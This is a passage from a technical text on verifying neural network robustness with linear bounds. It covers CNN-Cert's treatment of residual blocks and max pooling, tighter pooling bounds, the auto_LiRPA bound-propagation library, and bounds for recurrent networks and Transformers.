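A residual network contains *skip connections*, which add the input of a block to its output. In the blocks that CNN-Cert handles, the input $z$ goes through a convolution, an activation function and another convolution, and the block then adds $z$ to the result. If $A_{\text{act}}$ holds the coefficients for the activation and the second convolution, and $W$ is the first convolution's filter, then the coefficients for the whole block are

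$$A_{\text{res}}=A_{\text{act}}*W+I$$

The identity $I$ accounts for the skip connection. Adding it to the coefficients, instead of bounding the two paths separately, lets terms from the two paths cancel. Suppose a block computes $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The true range is −1 to 0, but interval arithmetic gives −2 to 1 because it treats $x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ as independent. For the upper bound, CNN-Cert replaces the ReLU with its lower line, which the adaptive rule sets to $x$, giving $x-x=0$. For the lower bound, it uses the upper line $(x+1)/2$, giving $x/2-1/2$, whose minimum is −1, so both bounds are exact.

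*Batch normalisation* rescales the values inside a network to make training easier. During training, the scale depends on the other images in the batch. At test time, the layer uses a fixed mean μ and variance $s^2$ that it recorded during training:

$$y=g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+\delta}}+h$$

The numbers $g$ and $h$ are learned, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With everything except $x$ fixed, this is a scaling and a shift, so CNN-Cert includes it without adding any error. *Dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, needs no treatment because it does nothing at test time.

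### Max pooling

A *max-pooling* layer divides its input into small windows, usually 2 × 2, and passes on only the largest value in each. (Average pooling is linear and needs no relaxation.) The maximum depends on several inputs at once, so the bounding lines become planes. Suppose that input $y_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. CNN-Cert first discards any input that can never be the largest. For the others, it uses this upper bound:

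$$U(y)=\sum_i\frac{u_i-\gamma}{u_i-l_i}(y_i-l_i)+\gamma,\qquad \gamma_0=\frac{\sum_i\frac{u_i}{u_i-l_i}-1}{\sum_i\frac{1}{u_i-l_i}}$$

The number γ equals $\gamma_0$, unless $\gamma_0$ is below the largest $l_i$ or above the smallest $u_i$, in which case γ equals that limit.

For two inputs between 0 and 1, $\gamma_0=(1+1-1)/(1+1)=0.5$, and the plane is

$$U(y)=0.5\,y_1+0.5\,y_2+0.5$$

The plane equals the maximum, 1, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). It gives 0.5 instead of 0 at (0, 0), and 1.5 instead of 1 at (1, 1).

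The proof that the plane never falls below the maximum starts from the corners where one input is at its upper limit and the rest are at their lower limits. The plane equals the maximum at these corners, and because the maximum is convex, the plane is at least as high as the maximum at any weighted average of them. A point beyond these averages can be moved to one of them by lowering inputs other than the largest. This lowers the plane but leaves the maximum unchanged, so the plane must have been high enough at the original point. A point on the near side, towards the corner where all inputs are at their lower limits, can be moved to one of the averages by raising its largest input. No slope exceeds 1, so the plane rises by no more than the maximum does, and it must again have been high enough at the original point.

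The lower plane has the same slopes. In the example it is $0.5y_1+0.5y_2$, the average of the two inputs, which cannot exceed the larger one.

### Tighter bounds for pooling

Later researchers found better planes. Ti-Lin, which Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*, chooses the planes that enclose the smallest volume. The volume under a plane depends only on its height at the centre of the input region, so Ti-Lin needs the valid upper plane that is lowest there. MaxLin, from Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead keeps the highest point of the upper plane as low as possible. For inputs between 0 and 1, the rules give these upper planes:

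| Method | Two inputs | Centre | Highest | Four inputs | Centre | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert | $(y_1+y_2)/2+0.5$ | 1 | 1.5 | $(y_1+y_2+y_3+y_4)/4+0.75$ | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Ti-Lin | $y_1+y_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MaxLin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, all three planes enclose the same volume but have very different peaks. With four inputs, as in an ordinary 2 × 2 window, CNN-Cert's plane is worse in both volume and peak.

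Xiao and colleagues put both rules into CNN-Cert's program and left the rest unchanged. They tested each network on 10 images. The table shows average ℓ∞ radii.

| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.0120 | 0.0186 | 0.0209 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.00108 | 0.00129 | 0.00147 |

Across all the networks and norms tested, Ti-Lin's radii were 19% to 69% larger than CNN-Cert's, and MaxLin's were 36% to 111% larger than CNN-Cert's, for about the same running time. The gain is usually smaller over 3DCertify, a verifier that searches through many possible planes and already does much better than CNN-Cert's formula. MaxLin's radii were 1% to 6% larger than 3DCertify's on nine of 11 networks, 40% larger on one and slightly smaller on another, and MaxLin ran up to five times faster.

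MaxLin does better than the smallest-volume rule here because pooling usually comes after a ReLU. The upper line of an undecided ReLU is too high over most of its range, and a sloping plane passes on part of that excess, while a flat one does not. The smallest-volume rule does better when the verifier handles the ReLUs more exactly. α,β-CROWN can split undecided ReLUs into active and inactive cases, which removes the excess. On a five-layer MNIST network, it certified 85 of 99 images with Ti-Lin's planes and 68 with MaxLin's. With its own pooling bounds, which it adjusts over many rounds, it certified nine and ran out of time on the other 90.

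It is also possible to avoid planes altogether, because a maximum can be written exactly with a ReLU:

$$\max(y_1,y_2)=y_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1-y_2)$$

For two inputs between 0 and 1, the usual upper line for this ReLU gives the same plane as CNN-Cert. With four inputs, comparing them one after another adds error at each step, and the resulting plane reaches 1.875, higher than any of the four-input planes in the table. Rewriting pooling as ReLUs also did worse in a test where Xiao and colleagues changed only the treatment of pooling. At a radius of 0.03 on one MNIST network, α,β-CROWN certified 50% of the images with Ti-Lin and 15% with the pooling layers rewritten as ReLUs.

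In *CAPM*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) got much better results from rewriting. They combined it with Wong and Kolter's dual method and used simple intervals to bound each comparison quickly. On a small CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 0.0024, CAPM certified 87.5% of the correctly classified images, while PRIMA, a slower verifier that bounds groups of neurons jointly, certified 26%. On MNIST, PRIMA certified at least as many images as CAPM in all nine settings, but took up to 200 times as long. The two verifiers differ in much more than their treatment of pooling, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that rewriting gives tighter bounds.

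### What CNN-Cert certified

Boopathy and colleagues usually averaged over 10 random test images, each with a random rival class, because some of the competing methods were slow. When they repeated two of the tests with 100 images, they got 0.0124 instead of 0.0120 for LeNet, and 0.0500 instead of 0.0492 for a four-layer network. The table gives some of the ℓ∞ radii. A "plain" network has only convolutions and ReLUs before its output, and ResNet-2 and ResNet-4 have two and four residual blocks.

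| Network | Fast-Lin's lines | Adaptive lines | Best attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain, 4 layers | 0.0406 | 0.0491 | 0.1488 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, plain, 7 layers | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0229 | 15 |
| MNIST, LeNet with pooling | 0.0113 | 0.0120 | 0.1705 | 9.5 |
| MNIST, ResNet-2 | 0.0183 | 0.0197 | 0.0348 | 2.3 |
| MNIST, ResNet-4 | 0.0153 | 0.0166 | 0.0676 | 28 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.4773 | 5,492 |

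In the main experiments on plain networks, CNN-Cert's radii were 14% to 25% larger than Fast-Lin's. This gain comes from CROWN's adaptive lines, not from the convolutional form. When CNN-Cert used Fast-Lin's lines, its radius was the same as Fast-Lin's, and its radii matched CROWN's on an eight-layer ReLU network. For tanh, better-fitting lines improved on CROWN, raising the ℓ∞ radius on an eight-layer network from 0.0051 to 0.0124. For the sigmoid, the gain was 2%.

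But on a network with five residual blocks, the adaptive lines lowered the certified radius by 22% in the ℓ2 norm and 31% in the ℓ1 norm. So the smallest-area rule can fail on a trained network as well as on a constructed example.

Boopathy and colleagues also compared CNN-Cert with a method that solves the dual of Wong and Kolter's linear program rather than quickly approximating the solution. On the four-layer MNIST network, CNN-Cert was 366 times faster and certified a radius 8% larger. The larger radius is surprising, because the full linear program should be at least as tight when both methods use the same pre-activation bounds. CNN-Cert probably started from better ones.

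On a fully connected network with two layers of 20 neurons, Reluplex could compute the exact minimum distortion, which was 0.0830. CNN-Cert certified 0.0371, a little under half of that, and the linear program did almost no better, at 0.0372. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, CNN-Cert took about an hour and a half per image to certify a change of less than a tenth of one brightness step, which is too small to be of practical use. The smallest change found by an attack was about 1,600 times larger.

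### Comparing architectures by their certified radius

LeNet had a smaller certified radius with pooling than without it, and adding batch normalisation to a four-layer network made its certified radius much smaller. Boopathy and colleagues suggest that such findings give insight into how architecture affects certified robustness, and that CNN-Cert could help in the search for more robust networks.

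Their tables also include a much cruder certificate based on a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a limit for the whole network, and dividing the margin by that limit gives a certified radius. The calculation takes a fraction of a millisecond but ignores which neurons are active near the image.

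| Network | Norm | CNN-Cert | Lipschitz bound | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet with pooling | ℓ∞ | 0.0120 | 0.0002 | 0.1705 |
| LeNet without pooling | ℓ∞ | 0.0273 | 0.0001 | 0.1240 |
| 4 layers with batch normalisation | ℓ2 | 0.0333 | 0.3023 | 0.8678 |
| 4 layers without | ℓ2 | 0.1794 | 0.0491 | 3.1407 |

CNN-Cert's certified radius for LeNet is more than twice as large without pooling, but attacks needed a larger change to fool the version with pooling. The smallest change that fools each network could be anywhere between its certified radius and the change found by the attack. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the figures don't show which network is more robust. The pooling planes account for much of the difference in certified radii. MaxLin raised the radius of the same pooled network from 0.0120 to 0.0209, which closes more than half of the gap to the version without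 pooling. In the ℓ2 norm, it closes a bit more than a third.

With batch normalisation, the cruder method certified an ℓ2 radius nine times larger than CNN-Cert's. If both are correct, CNN-Cert's bound was at least nine times too small on average. The ranking of the two networks also changes, because the best certificate is now 0.3023 with batch normalisation and 0.1794 without. However, the larger radius is valid only if the Lipschitz constant includes the scaling by batch normalisation, and Boopathy and colleagues describe that constant only as a product of layer weights.

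That doubt does not apply to a plain two-layer MNIST network, on which the Lipschitz bound also certified a larger ℓ2 radius than CNN-Cert, 0.2574 against 0.1572. Its advantage disappears with depth because every layer adds a factor to the product. With eight layers, it certified a radius of 0.0017, compared with 0.0877 for CNN-Cert. As with interval bounds, a user can compute both and keep the better result.

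Showing that one network is less robust than another requires an attack on the first that succeeds at a radius a verifier has certified for the second. A few of the results meet this condition. For example, the best attacks on ResNet-2 needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.0348, which is below the 0.0491 that CNN-Cert certified for the plain four-layer network, so the plain network was more robust to ℓ∞ changes on average. This compares only one trained network of each kind. A general claim about skip connections would require many networks of each design, trained in the same way and to similar accuracy.

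A search that ranks designs by certified radius would favour networks that are easy to bound as well as networks that are hard to fool. This is reasonable for someone who needs a certificate, because a robust network doesn't help them if the verifier cannot prove that it is robust. But the ranking depends on the verifier, so a design with max pooling that does badly under CNN-Cert's planes might do well under MaxLin's.

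## Computing bounds automatically for any computational graph

CNN-Cert has a separate formula for each kind of block it accepts, such as a residual block or a pooling layer. A network that joins the same operations in a different way needs a new formula and new code. Until 2020, different groups extended linear bounds to residual, graph and recurrent networks and to Transformers, and each wrote a program for one design only. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, compare this with the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to derive and program the gradients of every new network by hand.

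Their library, auto_LiRPA, automates that work for bounds. LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis", a family of methods that includes Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly. The user writes only the ordinary computation from input to output in PyTorch, a deep learning framework, and the library derives bounds for any value in that computation.

CROWN's backward pass resembles automatic differentiation. However, automatic differentiation needs only the values the network computed for one input, and there is only one correct gradient. A bounding line must hold over a range of values, so the library must first find that range, which can take another backward pass, and then choose among many valid lines. A gradient pass also usually starts from a single number, the training loss, while a bounding pass keeps a separate row of coefficients for every output it bounds.

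### The graph and its rules

A computational graph represents a calculation as nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Input nodes hold values such as pixels, weights or constants. Every other node applies one operation to the values that reach it, and its result can go to several other nodes.

The function ReLU($x$) − $x$, for $x$ between −1 and 1, is a small example. It is CNN-Cert's residual block with the signs reversed. Its graph has an input node $x$, a node $r$ = ReLU($x$) and an output node $o=r-x$, so both $r$ and $o$ use the value of $x$.

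Each operation needs a bounding rule that gives one linear function below it and one above it, valid over the range of its inputs. Additions, convolutions and other linear operations are their own bounds. Activation functions use the lines described earlier. An operation on two changing values, such as a product, needs planes. If $a$ lies between $l_a$ and $u_a$, and $b$ between $l_b$ and $u_b$, then $(a-l_a)(b-l_b)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a plane below the product:

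$$ab\ \ge\ l_b\,a+l_a\,b-l_a l_b$$

The same argument with the other limits gives a second plane below the product and two above it. These four planes form the *McCormick envelope*. A product of two changing matrices needs no further rule, because each of its entries is a sum of such products.

### Forward and backward mode

In *forward mode*, the library starts at the input and bounds each node below and above by linear functions of the input. In the example, $r$ lies between $x$ (the lower line with slope 1) and $(x+1)/2$. Subtracting $x$ gives bounds of 0 and $(1-x)/2$ on the output.

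*Backward mode* starts at the output and maintains a bound of this form:

$$o\ \ge\ \sum_i A_i h_i+d$$

Here $h_i$ is the value at node $i$, $A_i$ is its coefficient and $d$ is a constant. At first, the output has coefficient 1 and all other coefficients and $d$ are zero, so the inequality is just $o\ge o$. The algorithm then picks a node and uses the node's rule to replace its term. As in CROWN, the sign of the coefficient determines whether it uses the lower or the upper function. It then adds the new coefficients to those of the node's inputs.

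The algorithm uses a queue to decide the order in which it processes nodes. Before starting, it counts each node's users, leaving out any that don't affect the output. It lowers a node's count by one whenever it processes one of that node's users, and an operation enters the queue only when its count reaches zero. By then, its coefficient includes the contributions from all paths. Input nodes never enter the queue, because their coefficients are the result.

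| After processing | Lower bound on the output | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $o$ | $o$ |
| The subtraction | $r-x$ | $r-x$ |
| The ReLU | $x-x=0$ | $(x+1)/2-x=(1-x)/2$ |

The upper bound is largest at $x=-1$, where it equals 1. The resulting range, 0 to 1, is exact, whereas interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2.

Getting the exact lower bound also depends on the slope of the ReLU's lower line. With slope $a$, the bound is $(a-1)x$, whose minimum is $a-1$, so slope 1 gives 0 but slope 0 gives only −1. These two slopes tie under the smallest-area rule. CROWN uses slope 1, but the rule as Xu and colleagues write it gives slope 0.

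To see why the queue has to wait, suppose a network computes $3h-h$, where $h$ = ReLU($z$), $z$ lies between −1 and 1, and $3h$ is a node of its own. The subtraction first gives $h$ a coefficient of −1, so if the algorithm processed $h$ immediately, it would use the upper line. When the coefficient 3 arrived from the other path, it would have to process $h$ again with the lower line, which gives a lower bound of −1 if that line has slope 0. By waiting, the algorithm gets a coefficient of 3 − 1 = 2 and the exact lower bound, 0. If it processed $h$ only once, before the 3 arrived, it would lose that contribution and its bound could be false.

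Constants need similar care, because a constant passed down every arrow entering a node would be counted again wherever the paths rejoin. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes an independent C++ implementation that passes each constant down only one of those arrows.

When only input nodes remain, the library minimises the linear function over the threat model. If each input $x_j$ has its own range from $l_j$ to $u_j$, the minimum of $a^\top x+c$ is

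$$c+\sum_j \min\{a_j l_j,\ a_j u_j\}$$

For an ℓp ball, this step uses the same dual-norm formula as CROWN. The backward pass depends on the shape of the threat model only in this step, which the library also uses to find the ranges of earlier nodes. A new threat model therefore needs a routine that minimises and maximises a linear function over it, but no new rules for the network's operations. auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* documents ready-made routines for ℓp balls, changes to a limited number of input values, and synonym substitutions, as well as a template for writing others.

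### Why sound rules give a sound bound

The inequality is true at the start, and each step keeps it true because the rule replaces a term with something no larger. Since the graph has no loops, the algorithm processes every operation once and stops with a bound in terms of the inputs alone. So if every rule is valid over the range given to it, the final bound is valid however the operations are connected, and a new architecture made of operations that already have rules needs no new proof.

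This argument assumes exact arithmetic. LeCates and Wu point out that current tools, including theirs, use floating-point numbers, so the guarantee holds only up to rounding error. The argument also assumes that the code for each rule is correct, and one faulty rule can invalidate every bound that depends on it. Work on machine-checked proofs has begun to address this. *TorchLean* (2026) formalises bound propagation over graphs in the proof checker Lean. It computes bounds itself only for small demonstration graphs, but it can check certificates from an external verifier.

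### Where forward mode loses precision

Forward mode gave the exact answer for ReLU($x$) − $x$, but it can do worse than backward mode when a network has more layers. Xu and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, where $x_1$ lies between −2 and 2 and $x_2$ between −1 and 3:

$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2),\qquad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_1+4x_2)$$

$$b_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(4a_1-2a_2),\qquad b_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a_1+a_2),\qquad f=b_2-2b_1$$

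They use slope 0 for the lower line of every undecided ReLU. The true range in the table comes from checking each combination of active and inactive ReLUs.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −56 | 32 |
| Forward mode | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward mode | −42 | 24.3 |
| True range | −33 | 18.9 |

The two modes differ in how they treat $a_1$, which affects the output through both $b_1$ and $b_2$. A lower bound on $f$ needs an upper bound on $b_1$ and a lower bound on $b_2$. Forward mode computes these separately, so it uses the upper line for $a_1$ in one and the lower line in the other. Backward mode adds the coefficients of $a_1$ from the two paths, −3.5 and 2, and then bounds only −1.5$a_1$.

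### Finding the ranges of the hidden neurons

Backward mode still needs pre-activation bounds for the nonlinear operations. CROWN's extra backward passes usually give the tightest bounds but require a lot of computation, so the library also offers methods that require less.

Let $r$ be the time for one ordinary pass through the network, $D_x$ the number of input values that can change, $D_y$ the number of outputs to bound, and $N$ the total number of neurons that need bounds, including outputs. The last column of the table applies to an MNIST classifier with 784 pixels, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, and ten scores.

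| Name in the library | Ranges of hidden neurons | Bound on the output | Time | Approximate multiple of $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Intervals | Intervals | $O(r)$ | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP | Intervals | Backward | $O(D_y r)$ | 10 |
| Forward+Backward | Forward | Backward | $O((D_x+D_y)r)$ | 794 |
| CROWN | Backward | Backward | $O(Nr)$ | 3,082 |

These multiples ignore constant factors, and a graphics processor can do much of the work in parallel. An implementation can also skip many of CROWN's passes. LeCates and Wu compute intervals first and run backward passes only for ReLUs whose range includes both negative and positive values. A ReLU that is always active or always inactive is linear over its range, so a tighter range would not change its rule. The shortcut would lose precision with a sigmoid, whose bounding lines improve as its range narrows.

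The fully backward method is the natural first choice for a final certificate on a network of moderate size. Training needs new bounds at every step, so intervals plus one backward pass is more practical, especially because treating the loss as the output reduces $D_y$ to 1. Forward plus backward makes sense when few inputs change. If the only input is a rotation angle, $D_x$ is 1, and forward mode takes about as much computation as intervals while still tracking how each neuron depends on the angle.

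The methods that need less computation can fail completely on networks that weren't trained to be easy to certify. Xu and colleagues tried to certify a small, normally trained Transformer that classifies the sentiment of a text, allowing one word to change to a synonym. The network was correct on 82.0% of the unchanged test texts. Intervals certified 0.6%, forward mode 60.6%, and forward plus backward 65.0%. On a recurrent network trained the same way, intervals again certified 0.6% and the other two methods certified nothing.

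A user can combine different methods within one network. The library accepts ranges from another source, computes its own, and keeps the tighter of the two. This is safe only if the supplied ranges are valid for the same threat model.

### Weights as inputs

Weights are input nodes in the graph, just as pixels are. A weight usually has a fixed value, but a user can give it a range instead and ask how the output changes with the weights. The first layer multiplies the changing weights by a fixed image, which is still a linear operation. Later layers multiply changing weights by activations that also change, so the library needs the rule for products. For example, if a weight is between 0.9 and 1.1 and an activation $a$ is between 0 and 1, the McCormick planes include $0.9a$ below the product and $1.1a$ above it.

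Xu and colleagues used this to study a hypothesis about why some trained networks do better than others on new data. According to this hypothesis, networks *generalise* well when training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They built a training objective from a guaranteed upper bound:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)\ \le\ \mathcal L(\theta_0)+C_U(\theta_0)\qquad\text{for all } \|\theta-\theta_0\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

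Here $\theta_0$ is the current weights, $\mathcal L$ is the loss and $C_U$ is the most the loss can rise according to the bounds. Minimising the right-hand side makes the loss small throughout the neighbourhood of $\theta_0$.

They trained small networks on 1% or 10% of the images in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, with three batch sizes for each. They then bounded how much the loss could rise if the weights of each layer changed by up to 1% of their Euclidean length. In all 12 settings, this bound was about 2.5 to 5 times smaller for the networks trained with the new objective. With 10% of MNIST in a single batch, for instance, it was 1.83 instead of 4.55. These networks also tended to be more accurate on test images, especially with very large batches.

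Xu and colleagues treat the accuracy gain as some evidence for the hypothesis, but they cannot rule out that it came from a side effect of the objective. The flatness measurements are also hard to interpret because they are upper bounds. A large value can mean a loose bound instead of a steep loss, and the new objective directly rewards small bounds. Plots of the loss around one pair of networks did show a flatter surface for the new objective, but only along two directions. A bound of 1.83 on the rise in loss is also considerable, since a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

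The auto_LiRPA example for weight changes uses intervals plus a backward pass by default, and full backward bounds are available too.

### Derivatives and general formulas

The library can also bound a network's derivatives. Li and colleagues explain that it adds a node to the graph for each operation's local derivative and connects these nodes according to the chain rule. The derivative is then an output of the larger graph, so the same algorithm bounds it. Engineers need such bounds to prove that a neural controller keeps a continuously moving system stable.

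The algorithm does not require the graph to be a neural network. In *GEAR*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply linear bound propagation to general optimisation problems, in which a solver has to find the smallest value of a formula subject to constraints and prove that it is the smallest. GEAR solved 421 of 505 test problems within three minutes each, while the commercial solver Gurobi solved 401. Sixteen of the problems remained unsolved by any of the six solvers in the comparison, and all of these contain exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms. Zhou and colleagues had to design tighter rules for products, quotients and powers, which are rare in neural network verification but common in these optimisation problems.

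### What the library supports in 2026

Li and colleagues list these among the operations available in α,β-CROWN, which uses auto_LiRPA to compute its bounds:

| Kind | Operations |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic and elementary functions | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, absolute value, exponential, logarithm, square root, sine, cosine, tangent, arctangent |
| Activation functions | ReLU, hard tanh, tanh, sigmoid, GELU |
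| Operations across several values | Sum, mean, maximum, minimum, softmax |
| Layers | Fully connected, convolution, transposed convolution, matrix multiplication, dropout |
| Rearrangement | Reshaping, transposing, joining, slicing, gathering |

In practice, this covers most of what verification researchers currently work on. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark of the 2026 competition and won again. Luna, the C++ implementation, supports much less. The only activation functions it handles are ReLU and sigmoid, and it can tune the slopes only for ReLU. LeCates and Wu found that, on the 2025 competition benchmarks Luna supports, its bounds were at least as tight as auto_LiRPA's and its overall running time was lower.

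auto_LiRPA is still under development. Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA*, a copy of the project's introduction and change log, records that bounds on derivatives gained support for more functions, including tanh and sigmoid, in December 2025. The current version needs Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later.

An operation on the list may not support every method, because each operation has separate code for intervals, forward mode and backward mode. Even a supported operation may not get a useful bound, as α-CROWN's poor results with the Mish activation function showed.

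### Adding an unsupported operation

The easiest solution is to rewrite the operation in terms of supported ones. For example, the absolute value of $x$ equals ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$). An exact rewriting keeps the bounds sound, but it can make them much looser. Consider $x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, written as $x\cdot x$. The product rule treats the two factors as independent, and its first lower plane becomes $-2x-1$, which falls to −3 at $x=1$. Interval arithmetic gives a tighter lower bound of −1, and the true minimum is 0.

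A rule for the square itself avoids this. The graph curves upward, so over a range from $l$ to $u$ the chord lies above it and the tangent at any point $m$ lies below it:

$$2mx-m^2\ \le\ x^2\ \le\ (l+u)x-lu$$

For $x$ between −1 and 1, with $m=0$, this gives the exact range, 0 to 1. The library already has an operation for squares, so a user only has to call it instead of multiplying $x$ by itself.

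For an operation with no good rewriting, the user can supply a rule. auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* sets out the procedure:

1. Define the operation as a PyTorch function, with a symbolic name by which the library can recognise it in the graph.
2. Call this function from the network's code.
3. Write a class that contains the bounding rules.
4. Pass the library a table linking the name to the class, through the `custom_ops` argument.

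The class needs the ordinary computation and a method for each kind of bound the user wants. The library has a default interval method that works for any monotonic function. The backward method takes the coefficients that have reached the node and returns new coefficients for each of the node's inputs, along with the constants.

The user should test the new rule before trusting any certificate that depends on it. A good test draws many ranges, including some that are entirely negative, entirely positive, very narrow or on both sides of zero. In each range, it compares the function with both bounds at the ends and many points between. Narrow ranges matter because computing a chord's slope involves dividing by the width of the range, which can cause numerical errors. The test should also use both positive and negative coefficients, since the backward method swaps the upper and lower bounds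 when the coefficient's sign changes.

After that, the user can put the operation into a small network, compute bounds, and run the network on random inputs, the corners of the threat model and inputs that an attack finds. If any output is clearly outside the bounds, there is a mistake. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition tool, ACT, that automatically makes the same kind of comparison to detect unsound verifier code.

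A rule that passes such tests can still fail between the sampled points or on a range that was never tested. For a smooth function of one variable, the calculation that SLiR uses can determine whether a line is a valid bound over the whole range. The line is valid if it is on the correct side of the function at both ends of the range and wherever the two have the same slope.

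## Recurrent networks and Transformers

auto_LiRPA has rules for every operation in a typical recurrent network or Transformer, but the resulting bounds are often loose. One reason is that these networks multiply values that both depend on the input. In a fully connected or convolutional layer, one factor of every product is a fixed weight. Transformers also use softmax and layer normalisation, which divide by quantities that change with the input. Recurrent networks repeat the same operations many times, so small errors in the bounds have many chances to grow.

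### Errors that grow over time steps

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its *state*, as a memory. In the simplest kind, the state after step $t$ is

$$h_t=\tanh(W h_{t-1}+U x_t+b)$$

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. To bound its outputs, a verifier *unrolls* it by writing out one copy of the layer per step. For a text of 50 words, the unrolled network is 50 layers deep, and a new word enters at each layer.

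How fast the bounds loosen depends on the weights and the method. Suppose the state has two entries, each between −1 and 1, so the possible states form a square, and each step only rotates the state by 45 degrees. After eight steps, the state is back where it started. Interval arithmetic can't represent a tilted square, so at each step it encloses the square in an upright one with sides √2 times as long. After eight steps, its ranges are 16 times too wide. If each step instead multiplied every entry by its own number between 0 and 1, the intervals would stay exact and never widen.

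*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports a similar contrast in trained text classifiers. The experiment put 1,024 neutral words in front of a document and measured how the certified radius changed with distance. The interval bounds collapsed on GRU and LSTM networks, two widely used recurrent designs, but not on two models that update each state entry separately with a nonnegative multiplier. Tracking linear dependence helped the GRU and LSTM only a little. In a run with 50 documents, a method that tracks it kept a tenth of its short-range radius at a distance of 1,024 words for 24% of the documents on the LSTM and for none on the GRU.

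LSTMs and GRUs are also harder to bound because they contain *gates*. An LSTM updates its memory $c_t$ by

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t$$

The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are sigmoids, so they lie between 0 and 1. They control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new information $g_t$, a tanh, to add. All of these values depend on the input, so each step multiplies one varying value by another.

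POPQORN (Ko, Lyu et al., 2019) extended CROWN's approach to simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. It treats a combination such as a sigmoid times a tanh as a single function of two variables and encloses it between two planes, which avoids adding up separate errors for the sigmoid, the tanh and the product. It can also certify a separate radius for each element of a sequence, which gives some indication of which words or time steps the answer is most sensitive to.

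### Planes for a product

Transformers need bounds for plain products. Suppose $q$ lies between $l_q$ and $u_q$, and $k$ between $l_k$ and $u_k$. The four planes of the McCormick envelope are

$$qk\ \le\ u_k q+l_q k-l_q u_k,\qquad qk\ \le\ l_k q+u_q k-u_q l_k$$

$$qk\ \ge\ l_k q+l_q k-l_q l_k,\qquad qk\ \ge\ u_k q+u_q k-u_q u_k$$

If both values lie between 0 and 1, the upper planes are simply $q$ and $k$, and the lower planes are 0 and $q+k-1$.

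| $(q,k)$ | Product | Upper planes | Lower planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Each plane is exact along two edges of the box and least accurate at the corner where the other two edges meet. The error there equals the product of the two ranges' widths. Doubling both widths quadruples this error, so loose bounds in one layer make the bounds on products in the next layer much looser.

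### How attention works

A Transformer represents its input as *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or patches of an image. Each token has a vector of numbers. An *attention* layer lets the tokens exchange information. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by a constant:

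$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. *Softmax* then turns the scores for token $i$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

The layer's output for token $i$ is the average of all the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$. Most Transformers run several such calculations, called *heads*, in parallel in each layer. A change to the input can alter the queries, keys and values together, so attention multiplies changing quantities twice, first the queries by the keys and then, after a softmax, the weights by the values.

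In 2020, Shi, Zhang and colleagues derived linear bounds for each part of a Transformer by hand and combined them into a verifier. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that this verifier always bounds the products in attention with the first upper plane and the first lower plane above.

*Layer normalisation* also makes verification harder. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation, it computes both from the current input, even at test time. If a vector has only two entries and they differ, the larger becomes 1 and the smaller becomes −1, ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero. If the ranges of the two entries overlap, a tiny change can flip both results. Real vectors are much longer and behave more smoothly,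 but the verifier still has to bound a division by a changing quantity. Researchers often simplify the network to avoid this. Liu and colleagues, for instance, verify models that leave out the variance calculation.

### Combining the product planes with a ReLU

At every point, the better of the two upper planes is the lower one. But the minimum of two planes is not a plane, and keeping both would multiply the number of bounds at each layer. Liu and colleagues write the minimum with a ReLU instead:

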